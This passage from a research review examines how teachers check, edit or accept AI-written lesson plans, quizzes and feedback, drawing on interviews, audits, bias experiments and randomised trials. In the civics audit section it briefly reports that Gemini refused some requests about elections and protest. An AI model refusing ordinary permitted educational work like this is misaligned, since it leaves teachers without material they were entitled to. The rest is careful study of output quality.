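For *Making ChatGPT Work For Me*, Keppler, Sinchaisri and Snyder (2024) watched 24 US teachers use GPT-4 for 15 minutes each in autumn 2023. The teachers chose their own tasks, and 55% of their 201 prompts asked for finished material, such as a quiz. Some were delighted with the result. A Spanish teacher planned to use ten multiple-choice questions in a quiz that Thursday. An English teacher said she could paste a review of common and proper nouns straight into her slides.

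Other drafts were not ready for students. Another Spanish teacher noticed that some comprehension questions contained words the class hadn't learned. A history teacher asked for a quiz in the style of a national exam, which mostly has questions about short passages, but the AI's questions didn't include any passages. The teacher said almost none of it was helpful.

The noun review may have needed little work because it depended less on what one class had learned or on the format of an exam. But the happier teachers may also have read less closely. The sessions recorded first reactions, and a teacher who liked a quiz on the screen may still have changed it before giving it to students. None of the 24 teachers used generative AI routinely yet, whereas the Swedish and Australian teachers had more experience with it, and perhaps more disappointments. Seventeen of the 24 answered a follow-up survey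 about two months later, and none reported using ChatGPT every week.

*A qualitative interview study exploring when generative AI supports and fails everyday K–12 teaching* also found large differences between tasks in its interviews with 30 teachers in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. AI helped with some tasks with little effort from the teacher, while others needed substantial work. It couldn't usefully support some tasks at all because of language limitations or policy restrictions. Averaging the amount of editing per teacher would hide these differences.

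For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in a large US school district that had adopted AI early. One social studies teacher wrote test questions about graphs by describing each graph to the AI, then heavily edited the questions because the AI had misunderstood the descriptions. Current models can read graphs, so this work has largely disappeared. Other reasons for editing are less likely to go away. For example, a middle-school teacher reviewed AI-written text because she wanted it to sound like her and seem approachable.

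A science teacher in the same study once gave students AI-written questions about a video, and one student asked whether ChatGPT had written them. When the teacher said yes, the student said this made sense because the questions were "weirdly worded".

### Reasons for editing and for leaving a draft alone

Teachers' reasons for editing overlap, but most fall into a few groups.

| Reason for editing | Example | Where it comes from |
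|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong dates in social studies | Dangol and colleagues |
| Level | Spanish words the class hasn't learned | Keppler and colleagues |
| Length | More feedback than a trainee would give | Fredriksson |
| Tone | Text that doesn't sound like the teacher | Dangol and colleagues |
| Local curriculum and culture | Instruction words that Victoria's exam doesn't use | Duggan |
| Realism | Half a coin in a word problem | Walkington and colleagues |
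| Relationship with the class | A guess at how one group will react | Duggan |

Some edits have little to do with students. A social studies teacher in the study by Keppler and colleagues liked the AI's unit plan but would have had to expand it to meet school administrators' standards. When a platform's records show that a teacher lengthened a plan, the change may therefore reflect what administrators want.

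Interviews offer less evidence about why teachers leave drafts alone than about why they rework them, probably because people are more likely to remember work they did than work they skipped. The most obvious reason is lack of time. An elementary teacher told Dangol and colleagues that when repeated changes to a prompt don't work, "I just move on." Teachers may also leave a draft alone because it is good enough, as the noun review seemed to be, or because the stakes are low. One teacher in the same district used AI to skip steps she considered "bureaucratic nonsense", much as teachers in Karnataka generated plans to keep on file. Teachers who are unsure of their own knowledge may defer to the AI, as someone who has never played Minecraft might.

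In interviews, teachers can't report errors they never noticed unless someone else has pointed them out. Lists of their reasons for leaving AI drafts unedited therefore make the choice look more deliberate than it was.

### What surveys ask about trust and checking

Surveys can reach far more teachers than interviews, but many are about AI in general. For *What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2024) surveyed 508 teachers between November 2022 and June 2023. They measured trust by averaging teachers' ratings of nine statements, such as "I fully trust using AI-based educational technology in my classroom," on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The overall average was 3.29, slightly above the midpoint.

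| Country | Teachers | Average trust | How the survey reached them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 99 | 3.71 | Professional development groups and teachers studying for a master's degree |
| Brazil | 41 | 3.69 | Social media, mailing lists and a professional network |
| Japan | 87 | 3.35 | Teachers' networks |
| Sweden | 111 | 3.21 | Professional groups, school heads and a national newsletter |
| Norway | 102 | 2.98 | Five upper secondary schools |
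| United States | 68 | 2.93 | One school district in New York State |

The averages are a weak basis for comparing countries because the researchers recruited teachers in such different ways. Teachers who join professional development groups may be keener on new tools than those who receive a survey from their employer. All 68 Americans worked in one district, which may not be typical of the country. Tao, Viberg and colleagues write in *Teachers' Perceived Benefits And Risks Of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* that most studies of teachers' views cover a single country or a small sample.

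The survey also provides little evidence about AI-written drafts. It covered many kinds of educational AI, including systems that identify off-task students, and much of the fieldwork took place before teachers had much experience with ChatGPT. The researchers defined trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to being ready to use the technology than to expecting it to do well. As with the trust survey in Karnataka, a teacher's score doesn't show whether they check what AI writes.

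The survey is more useful for explaining general attitudes. Trust was higher among teachers who saw more benefits (a correlation of 0.62) and lower among those with more concerns (−0.50). Age, gender and level of education made no clear difference. Edtech Insiders' *Teacher optimism on AI is dropping* uses the survey to argue that scepticism about AI isn't generational. That may be right, but the answers are more than three years old, and teachers' experience of AI has changed a great deal since.

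More recent polls often focus on how AI affects students. In the NPR/Ipsos poll, 54% of teachers said that AI makes it harder for students to develop critical thinking, and nearly six in ten said it is eroding trust between students and teachers, according to Edtech Insiders. That loss of trust may have more to do with cheating than with the quality of lesson plans. Neither figure measures how many teachers read an AI-written worksheet before handing it out.

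### When "I always check" is the expected answer

A survey that did ask teachers whether they check AI output would face another difficulty, because most teachers know what the answer should be. A teacher in the study by Dangol and colleagues said that using an AI-written lesson plan without going through it is "not okay". Others worried that students, parents or colleagues would see any use of AI as cheating. Duggan reports that many of the teachers in Sweden and Australia were suspicious of colleagues who claimed to use AI output unchanged. Given these attitudes, teachers who tell an interviewer that they send drafts unread are admitting that they don't do their job properly.

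The way researchers recruit and work with teachers can add to the pressure on them. Dangol and colleagues recruited teachers through an email from the district's director of educational technology. The mathematics teachers who used ChatGPT had two hours of training that covered bias and readability, then worked in front of researchers. They may have checked for problems with either more carefully than they would have alone.

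This pressure may explain part of the gap between interviews and platform records. Interviewees may also have remembered the drafts that needed the most work, or made changes that no platform recorded. The studies also involve different teachers, tools and materials. One teacher in Sweden or Australia explained all the reworking by saying "I'm a bit of a control freak", which suggests that at least some interviewees check more than their colleagues do.

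Surveys would probably get more honest answers by asking about a specific worksheet than by asking "Do you check AI output before you use it?", which encourages teachers to say yes. A survey could ask teachers to think of the last AI-written worksheet they used, then ask how much of it they read, how long they spent on it and what they changed. Some would still exaggerate, but it is easier to admit to skimming one worksheet on a busy day than to say that you don't check your teaching materials.

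## Audits and rating experiments on what is wrong with drafts and who notices

Teachers on Tutoria edited 22% of their drafts, but the platform's records don't show how many needed editing. Audits can provide some of that information. In an audit, researchers generate a set of drafts and judge each one against a fixed standard. Experiments can then test whether teachers notice what is wrong.

### An audit of 310 civics lesson plans

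Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, audited 310 lesson plans for eighth-grade civics in Massachusetts. They generated the plans in August 2024 with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (1.5 Flash) and Microsoft Copilot (based on GPT-4), so the results apply to models that are now more than two years old.

The researchers first asked ten local history teachers what they would type to get a lesson plan. Most wrote a broad request, and only two said they would ask the chatbot to revise its answer. So the researchers gave each chatbot two short prompts for each of the state's 53 civics standards, one for a lesson plan and one for a "highly interactive" lesson plan. They kept only the first answer, so the audit does not cover drafts revised through follow-up requests, which the seven mathematics teachers used heavily. Gemini refused some requests about elections and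 protest.

The researchers placed each of the plans' 2,230 activities on Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used scale of thinking skills. They didn't rely on the chatbots' wording, because many activities told students to "analyze" something they only had to explain.

| Level | What students do | Activities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recall facts or listen to a presentation | 1,010 | 45% |
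| Understand | Explain what the teacher has presented | 462 | 21% |
| Apply | Use the information, for example in a role play | 545 | 24% |
| Analyse | Compare sources or connect ideas | 85 | 4% |
| Evaluate | Reach and defend a conclusion | 31 | 1% |
| Create | Produce something of their own | 98 | 4% |

The demanding activities were often optional. About 7% of classroom activities reached the top three levels, compared with a quarter of homework and extension tasks. These figures may overstate how demanding the plans were, because the researchers counted only the most demanding task when a plan listed several under one heading. Asking Gemini for a "highly interactive" plan reduced the share of recall activities from 61% to 43%, but the share in which students created something barely changed (9% and 8%).

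The researchers measured inclusion on a scale by the education scholar James Banks, which runs from brief mentions of notable people to activities in which students take action on a social problem. They found that 94% of activities had no specific content about civil rights or marginalised groups. Nearly all the rest added such content without exploring how those groups experienced events. A ChatGPT plan on equal protection for race, gender and disability mentioned no disability rights activists and left out the Americans with Disabilities Act.

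The results look better when counted by lesson instead of by activity. *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans* (Klein, 2025) reports that 25% of ChatGPT's lessons, 23% of Copilot's and 27% of Gemini's included at least one activity about marginalised groups. But Torrey Trust told Klein that these figures may be lower in other states. Almost all of these activities came from lessons on standards that were already about diverse groups, and many states have fewer such standards.

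These percentages are not fault rates, since a recall activity isn't a mistake. Students need to know what the Articles of Confederation were before they can evaluate them. The researchers did not count factual errors or code human-written plans for comparison, but they cite earlier studies that found similar weaknesses in the lesson plans teachers sell to each other online. *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?* reports that trainee teachers' plans had historical nuance and rich inquiry more often than ChatGPT's, so the shallow activities were not simply what any inexperienced planner would produce.

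### Evidence on newer models

More recent evaluations measure different things, so it is hard to tell how far these weaknesses persist. *StudentBench* (2026) had expert tutors compare pairs of AI-written lesson plans for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. The tutors clearly preferred some models' plans to others', and Anthropic's Opus models did especially well. The ranking depends only on these preferences, so it would stay the same if every model improved equally, and it doesn't measure how many plans a teacher would need to repair. But the differences between models are a good reason not to apply one tool's fault rate to another.

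Obvious errors may have become rarer. Powell and Courchesne (2024), in *Opportunities and risks involved in using ChatGPT to create first grade science lesson plans*, spent 30 minutes refining a lesson on heredity with ChatGPT. The plan matched the curriculum, but intermediate drafts lacked details and included a nonexistent resource. *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026) describes a newer system with an AI agent to catch mathematical errors. The researchers saw no teacher identify such an error in a finished problem. However, the tasks in the two studies are too different to show whether errors have declined, and teachers may have missed some.

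### What a reader needs to see a fault

Anyone who knows the subject can spot some of the faults in a draft. Spotting others requires knowing the class or comparing many drafts.

| Where the fault is visible | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| On the page | The answer key marks a right answer wrong | Knowledge of the subject, and sometimes the textbook |
| In the fit with a class | The questions are too hard for these students | Knowledge of the students |
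| Across many drafts | Some groups get more praise and less criticism | Many comparable drafts, and information about who they were for |

Errors in the text of a draft can be hard to notice. Farooq and colleagues interviewed a Pakistani teacher who generated a paper of twelve questions and found that only three or four matched the textbook. Someone without the book open would have seen nothing wrong. Another teacher warned that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a teacher who doesn't know the subject would pass it on. Omissions are even harder to notice, because the reader has to think of what should have been there. The curators in Karnataka, for example, had to supply learning objectives that the model had left out.

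Outside auditors can check a draft against a textbook but can't judge whether it suits a class they have never met. The teachers who used the multi-agent mathematics system made many changes that depend on knowing the class. They asked for clearer mathematics or different vocabulary in 25 prompts, and for different numbers in 16, such as 75 percent instead of 90. Even so, 18 student comments described the mathematics in the personalised problems as unclear. One student couldn't work out whether a quantity was positive or negative. Teachers may therefore also miss ways in which a draft doesn't suit their class, and their students may be the first to notice.

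In the civics audit, Gemini suggested the same activity in 15 different lesson plans, which was to have students create their own hypothetical scenario. The activity is reasonable in any one plan, so a teacher who reads only that plan has no reason to remove it. A teacher who used Gemini all year would eventually notice the repetition. Differences across drafts in how a model treats groups of students are much harder to notice.

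### Biased feedback on identical essays

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested whether models change their feedback when they are told something about the student. They asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two of Meta's Llama models) to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." Since the essays stayed the same, consistent differences in the comments must come from the added sentence.

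The models gave students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled more praise and less constructive criticism. GPT-4o wrote to one student labelled Black, "Your personal story is powerful!" Students labelled White got more comments about evidence and the structure of their argument. For students labelled as English language learners, the models focused on spelling and grammar and commented less on ideas.

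The researchers identified the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback for each label, excluding common words and words about the essay topic. They then measured how often the models used each label's 20 words.

| Label | Share of distinctive words with no label | With the label | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 180% |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | 78% |
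| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 74% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 9% |

By design, this measure picks out the words that changed most, so the comments as a whole changed less than the percentages suggest.

A teacher who reads one comment at a time can't see this pattern. If a comment contained 30 counted words, it would include an average of about 0.3 words associated with the label "Black" if the model had been given no label, and about 0.9 if it had been given that one. Many comments written with the label would contain none of these words, and some written without it would contain one or two. "Powerful" can also be an accurate description of a story. The comment may need no correction in itself, but it lacks the criticism that the model would have given another student for the same essay.

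Reading the comments on a whole class's essays would help a teacher only a little, because the teacher would be comparing a few students with the others, and their essays would differ in quality and content. The researchers compared feedback on identical essays, and even then, they needed about 300 essays per label before their lists of distinctive words became stable. A school or vendor could run the same test by submitting a set of essays with and without labels, but a teacher on a drafting platform sees only one version of each comment.

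The pattern may also seem normal to teachers. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially White teachers, tend to overpraise minority students and withhold criticism from them. A teacher with this habit could read every comment closely and still approve the ones that praise too much.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in schools. Teachers may never tell a tool a student's race, although software linked to school records could supply it. When the researchers used only names associated with racial or gender groups, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Some differences may be helpful, since a student learning English may want more help with grammar. The four models are old. The researchers argue that such biases persist across generations of models, but current models would need to be tested separately.

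### Which material teachers prefer

Sarkar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Feedback to Choice*, asked experienced US mathematics teachers to compare human-written and AI-written lesson plans. Sixteen teachers completed the study, which ran from March to July 2024 and covered 529 pairs of plans. They saw the two plans side by side without knowing who or what wrote them. The AI plans came from GPT-4 with customised prompts and from a small Llama 2 model that the researchers fine-tuned on expert-designed plans. The human plans came from open repositories such as Illustrative Mathematics, so the study compared the AI plans with the work of professional curriculum designers rather than with plans teachers write for their own classes.

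| Part of the plan | Chose the human plan over GPT-4's | Chose the human plan over Llama 2's |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 64.1% | 56.8% |
| Main tasks | 67.0% | 59.5% |
| Closing activity | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| Whole plan | 63.6% | 55.8% |

The teachers preferred the human plans for their group work, discussion, and support for English learners and students with disabilities. They preferred the AI's closing activities. The preference for human plans over GPT-4's is fairly secure because it is based on 206 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The overall preference for human plans over Llama 2's could be due to chance. Results by grade are even less certain. For example, middle-school teachers slightly preferred GPT-4's plans to the human ones, but they compared only 28 such pairs.

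Preferring one plan is also different from finding fault with the other. A teacher may prefer the human plan even though the AI plan is usable, or choose the better of two bad plans. The results suggest which parts of an AI plan teachers are most likely to want to change, but not how many plans they would need to change.

Preferences also depend on the content. *Flawed but Memorable* (2026) describes a study by Lee and Song in which elementary teachers preferred AI explanations of simple programming concepts but human explanations of harder ones, such as iteration. The teachers had trouble telling the two apart. In a study by Cooper, described in *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), music teachers also had trouble telling AI lesson plans from human ones, yet they rated the human plans higher. People can apparently notice differences in quality without being able to tell whether a human or an AI wrote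 the material.

*AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), an experiment with 273 trainee teachers, supports the same conclusion. Each trainee received one comment on a mathematics learning goal from an expert, another trainee or a language model. They correctly identified the model's comments only 36% of the time, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. Their guesses were related to the comment's length, not to its quality as coded by the researchers. They rated the model's comments more highly when they believed a person had written them. But when they revised the learning goal, how much of the comment they used was clearly related only to its coded quality, not to who they thought had written it. However, the trainees were receiving feedback, not checking it before a student saw it.

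### Experiments with known errors

Planting errors in drafts directly tests whether teachers catch them, and including sound drafts shows how often teachers wrongly reject them. Few experiments have done this with practising teachers, and the two closest used marks and judgments about praise instead of AI-written teaching material.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 practising Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. Half of the teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw one with a single right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told a random half of each group that the suggested mark came from a colleague, and the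 other half that it came from an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who accepted the suggested mark would have been 3 points off. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers on average removed only about half of that error, even though they could work out the fair mark by counting. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the "AI" label increased the distance from a fair mark by 0.30 points when the suggestion was too harsh, but made no clear difference when it was too lenient.

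The averages don't show how many teachers noticed the error. A teacher may have recognised that the work was worth 2 and still decided not to give such a low mark. Some teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when grading. Every suggested mark was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would mistake a correct mark for a wrong one.

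The researchers' explanation for the harsh case is doubtful. They argue that teachers let harsh marks stand because they saw the AI as competent, but they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases. They collected these ratings after the teachers had given their marks, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect. The researchers have registered another trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether extra information helps teachers tell good AI advice from bad. A trial with both kinds of advice could measure how often teachers wrongly reject good advice as well as how often they catch bad advice.

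In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave participants both right and wrong AI advice. The participants were 47 trained tutors, with an average age of 22, and 48 people recruited online. After a short lesson on effective praise, they judged whether tutors' messages to students met its standard. In some rounds they also saw GPT-4's verdict, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong in 4 of every 20 cases.

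The table shows the results when participants saw only the AI's verdict, without an explanation. The false alarm rates are calculated from the reported accuracy and detection figures.

| | Tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts that they rejected | 34% | about 25% |
| Right verdicts that they rejected | about 21% | about 13% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct verdicts. In 20 cases, they would reject on average 1.4 of the 4 wrong verdicts and 3.3 of the 16 right ones. That is an override rate of about 23%, close to Tutoria's edit rate, but seven in ten overrides were mistakes.

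Written explanations from the AI made the tutors worse at catching its errors. When they could read its reasoning, they rejected only 25% of its wrong verdicts and took about ten seconds per case instead of six. The cases were hard even without an AI verdict, when the tutors judged similar cases correctly 48% of the time.

The experiment is a weak comparison of experts and novices. The tutors were no more accurate than the other participants even without AI, perhaps because both groups had just taken the same lesson. The experiment also shows little about classroom teachers, who have more experience and know the students they are writing to.

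### Checking in a study and checking at work

The participants in these experiments knew they were there to judge the material, so they probably caught more visible errors than a teacher who mainly wants to send thirty comments at the end of the day. Errors were also common in the experiments. One in five AI verdicts shown to the tutors was wrong, as was every mark suggested to the Greek teachers. A teacher whose drafts are mostly sound has less reason to keep checking them.

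Studies may also underestimate teachers when raters judge lesson plans for an imaginary class. A rater can't notice that a plan repeats last week's activity, and no students suffer if the rater gets it wrong. Teachers planning for their own students have the knowledge and the motive to catch some faults that raters would miss.

But they seldom have the same amount of time. The mathematics teachers in the study by Sarkar and colleagues compared about two pairs of plans an hour, or roughly 15 minutes per plan. In Karnataka, most teachers using Shiksha Copilot prepared a whole lesson plan in less time.

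## Randomised trials of AI-assisted teaching and feedback

Randomised trials can measure how AI tools for teachers affect students. Researchers choose at random which teachers get a tool, so any later difference between the groups' students comes from either the tool or chance. Experiments with planted errors show whether teachers notice a fault in a draft, but not whether students learn more when teachers notice it.

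Randomised trials of AI-assisted teaching and feedback are rare. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University found that 52 of the 1,686 papers in a repository had strong causal evidence, and only 12 of the 52 tested tools for educators. Two recent trials found seemingly opposite effects. Turkish students became less motivated when their teachers had an AI tool for preparing materials, while students in a US economics course revised their essays better when their teaching assistants had AI suggestions.

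### A tool for preparing lessons in Turkey

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (June 2026), Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chain of private middle and high schools. The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025, according to Barshay's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026). *The Classroom AI Reality Check* reports that the tool drew on national curriculum materials, had presets for tasks such as planning and homework, and came with an hour of training.

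Reports differ on the trial's size. Edutopia's figure of 24 Turkish schools probably refers to this trial, but Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* and *The Classroom AI Reality Check* both report 14 schools, 193 teachers and 2,816 students in the final analysis.

The researchers randomised whole subject departments because colleagues in a department often share materials. The 85 departments averaged two or three teachers each. Some departments carried on as usual, some received the tool, and some received the tool plus weekly emails about how much they were using it. Teachers in the first group could still use any other AI tool, so the trial compared one customised tool with whatever teachers would have used anyway, which may have been ChatGPT.

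| Outcome | Students | Change in standard deviations | Where a middling student would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | All | −0.11 | 46th percentile |
| Exam results | All | No clear change | About the 50th percentile |
| Exam results | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.13 | 45th percentile |
| Confidence | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.18 | 43rd percentile |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell-shaped curve. The effects are small, but they come from ordinary lessons over most of a term.

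The researchers measured motivation only at the end, so they couldn't check whether the groups started out equally motivated. The analysis included more than 14,000 course ratings, about five per student, so many students would have had some teachers with the tool and some without. Differences between students are therefore unlikely to explain the result. Differences between departments are harder to rule out, because a few physics departments with dull courses could have ended up in the AI group by chance.

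Outside examiners set the exams, so teachers' own marking can't explain the lower scores. However, many students scored close to the maximum. A student who knew far more than the exam asked could have learned a little less without losing a mark, and one who learned more could barely score higher. The scores may therefore not show harm or benefit to the stronger teachers' students.

The label "lower-performing" may also be misleading. The researchers based it on how a teacher's classes had done before the trial compared with those of others in the same department, often only one or two colleagues. A class may have low marks because of its pupils rather than its teacher, so the result might mean that AI-written materials suited weaker classes badly, whoever taught them.

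### Two prompts per conversation

About two-thirds of the teachers' conversations with the tool were about producing materials, and only 16% were about instructional support, such as dealing with misconceptions or adapting work to different students. The median conversation had two prompts. The researchers, as quoted by Kirschner, conclude that teachers usually accepted the output with little iteration, "treating the tool as a generator of finished products".

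The prompts show that teachers seldom asked the tool to revise its work. Barshay reports that the researchers didn't observe lessons or analyse the materials, so it's unclear what teachers did next. They may have rewritten the materials elsewhere or adapted them while teaching, as teachers in Karnataka said they did. The Turkish tool may also have needed fewer prompts than an ordinary chatbot because it already had the curriculum.

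Sungu told Barshay that stronger teachers may treat the output as a first draft and revise it, while weaker ones may use it as it is. This would fit the exam results, but nobody measured how much either group revised. Stronger teachers may instead have used the same worksheets and explained them better, or noticed in class that an activity wasn't working and dropped it.

Pedro (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, summarises two other explanations the researchers offer. One is that AI-written materials lack the teacher's personal voice, so lessons become more uniform and less interesting. The other is that teachers think less about a lesson when a tool has written it. If the problem is voice, a teacher could solve much of it by replacing the model's examples with their own, even in a draft with no errors. If teachers are thinking less, changing a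 few examples would help less, because they still wouldn't have worked out why the lesson is structured as it is.

Motivation fell most among students whose teachers had already used AI heavily before the trial. This is surprising, because the tool should have changed least for those teachers. Perhaps those teachers used the tool more than their colleagues. They also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning during the trial, while teachers with less experience of AI became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that people are impressed by AI at first and notice its unintended effects later.

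Sungu describes something similar in his own university teaching. He says in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, a reprint of Barshay's column, that AI output looks great at first, but the examples and numbers don't make sense unless he works through them. He says improving the output takes as much time as he would otherwise have saved.

### Empty comment boxes in an economics course

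The trial in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* took place at the University of Michigan between January and April 2025. The 354 students in an introductory economics course each had two essays to write. For each, they submitted a first draft, received feedback from one of 11 teaching assistants, and then handed in a final version. The assistants reviewed 1,366 essays, counting first and final versions separately, and had AI suggestions for 703 of them.

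The AI suggestions came from a system called FeedbackWriter. It uses a rubric of about 35 things an essay should contain, such as the point that consumers and producers share the burden of a tax. For each item, GPT-4o highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the student has met the requirement and writes a comment. The assistant also sees a comment that instructors used in earlier semesters. The box for feedback to the student starts empty, and the assistant can insert either suggestion, write a new comment or leave it empty. The researchers chose this design to discourage assistants from relying too much on the AI.

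According to the paper's abstract, students were randomly assigned, but the researchers randomised the 11 assistants along with their whole classes. The two groups of assistants then swapped for the second essay, so each assistant worked once with the AI and once without it. The swap controls for lasting differences between assistants, such as how much each one usually writes. With only 11 assistants, though, the results could still shift if a few happened to be busier during one of the essays.

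Because the boxes started empty, assistants selected heavily, inserting only 3,141 of the 24,853 comments FeedbackWriter generated (one per rubric item), or about one in eight. If the boxes had already contained the AI's comments, an assistant would have had to delete about 30 per essay to get the same result, and the easiest option would have been to send them all. With empty boxes, the easiest option was to send nothing, so an inserted comment is better evidence that someone wanted the student to read it than a ready-made comment that nobody removed. It still doesn't prove that the assistant read the comment carefully, because inserting one takes only a click.

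Assistants edited only 18% of the AI and earlier comments after inserting them (806 of 4,489), close to Tutoria's edit rate of 22%. The people and tasks were different, but the similar rates suggest that empty boxes mainly affect which comments students receive and have little effect on how much each comment changes.

FeedbackWriter handled the rubric judgments in the opposite way. The AI first marked each item as met or missing, and its judgment stood unless the assistant reversed it. Assistants left 88.7% of the judgments unchanged, a figure as ambiguous as any other acceptance rate. An economics expert who independently rated 60 of the essays disagreed with the AI on about 15% of items, while the assistants reversed only 11%. The assistants may have let some wrong judgments stand, or read the rubric differently from the expert.

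In interviews, the assistants said they made their own judgment before looking at the AI's. They also preferred the AI to be too strict rather than too lenient. An assistant who is wrongly told that something is missing will look for the passage and find it, but has no particular reason to look when the AI wrongly reports that a requirement is met. One admitted that in the latter case "I might skip over something."

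Assistants reversed an average of 4.74 of the AI's judgments per first draft on the first essay and 0.67 on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to clearer rubrics. But the groups had swapped by then, so different assistants were using the AI, and they may have been less inclined to overrule it.

### How the assistants changed the suggestions

The researchers compared the suggestions with the comments students received, and asked the assistants about their edits. They describe the common changes but don't count how often each occurred.

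Many edits added information. The researchers had instructed the AI to ask guiding questions without revealing the answer, and assistants sometimes worried that students wouldn't know what to do with the questions. One added "Hint—it changes the type of good" to a question about pricing. Others quoted the sentence in the essay that needed work or named the section it was in.

Assistants also explained why a nearly correct answer fell short. For example, the rubric required students to call almond milk and oat milk "substitutes in consumption", but one student wrote only "substitutes". A general question about the two products might have left the student thinking this answer was enough. The assistant kept the AI's comment and added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

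When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, such as the difference between demand and quantity demanded, assistants replaced several of the AI's comments with a single broader one. FeedbackWriter handles each rubric item separately, so it can write five reasonable comments about one misunderstanding. An assistant who read only the comments might approve all five, because their common cause becomes clear only from the whole essay.

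Assistants also shortened comments, especially where the rubric was a simple checklist. They cut praise for partly correct answers and explanations of why a missing point mattered, and they abbreviated terms that students knew, such as by shortening "marginal benefit" to "MB". One explained that students are busy and tend to skip long comments.

Some of these edits worked against each other. For example, adding a hint makes a comment clearer but leaves the student less to work out. A student who reads that a price change affects the type of good may correct the essay without understanding why. The trial can't show which version would have been better for the student.

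### Better revisions, measured by an AI

| Average | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First-draft score | 47% | 50% |
| Final-draft score | 69% | 67% |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |
| Score on a later test | 59% | 56% |

The researchers found that AI suggestions raised final-draft scores by 5 percentage points, equivalent to meeting nearly two more rubric items, after adjusting for first-draft quality and for differences between students and between assistants. They report an effect size of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), which they compare to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

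That comparison overstates the gain. Final-draft scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a gain of 5 points is about 0.3 standard deviations and would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. The larger figure presumably comes from comparing the gain with the smaller variation that remains after the adjustments.

GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same rubric-based method that FeedbackWriter used to produce its comments. The researchers used the model because the assistants' scores varied a good deal from one assistant to another and the expert needed more than 13 hours to rate 60 essays. They argue that a model's known preference for its own writing shouldn't matter here, because students wrote the essays.

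But students revised the essays in response to comments based on the same kind of judgment as the scoring. If the AI wrongly treats a phrase as required for an item, its comment may lead students to add the phrase, and the scorer will then give them credit for it. The scorer disagreed with the expert on about five of the 35 items per essay, more than the gain of nearly two. Errors that affect both groups equally would cancel out, but errors that reach students through the comments would make the AI group look better. To measure this effect, the essays could be scored by a person who didn't know which ones had received AI-assisted feedback.

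The AI's comments may not have caused all of the improvement, because a checklist without any AI text might have produced part of it. Assistants using FeedbackWriter saw a separate box for each rubric item next to the essay. The other assistants had the same rubric and earlier comments in a spreadsheet that they had to open through a link. One assistant said that having all the items in view made them less likely to miss one.

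Students also revised better when their assistant had inserted more of the AI's constructive comments. Each additional comment was associated with a final score about half a percentage point higher. This is only a correlation. Assistants may have inserted more of these comments when an essay had gaps that were easy to fix, or on days when they were more thorough in general. The number of AI-written compliments they inserted had no clear link to the final score.

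Better revisions did not lead to higher scores on a later, optional quiz on the same economics. The AI group's raw average was slightly higher, but after adjustment there was no clear difference. The researchers held the quality of the final draft constant in their analysis, which could hide any learning that came from revising better. The effect of this choice is probably small, because in their model a final draft that is 5 points better goes with a quiz score only about half a point higher. The researchers suspect that revising an essay once gives too little practice to affect what students remember.

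Assistants spent about as long on each essay with the AI as without it, although all of them said in interviews that its suggestions were accurate enough to save time. With the AI, they gave students 82% more words of feedback in the same time, which may be why they felt faster.

### Ready-made drafts in live tutoring

Students can do well when tutors review drafted messages instead of writing their own from scratch. In the Eedi trial, tutors received complete messages from Google's LearnLM model and sent about three-quarters of them unedited. The median edit to the rest was 59 characters. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* compares these sessions with sessions in which human tutors wrote every message themselves.

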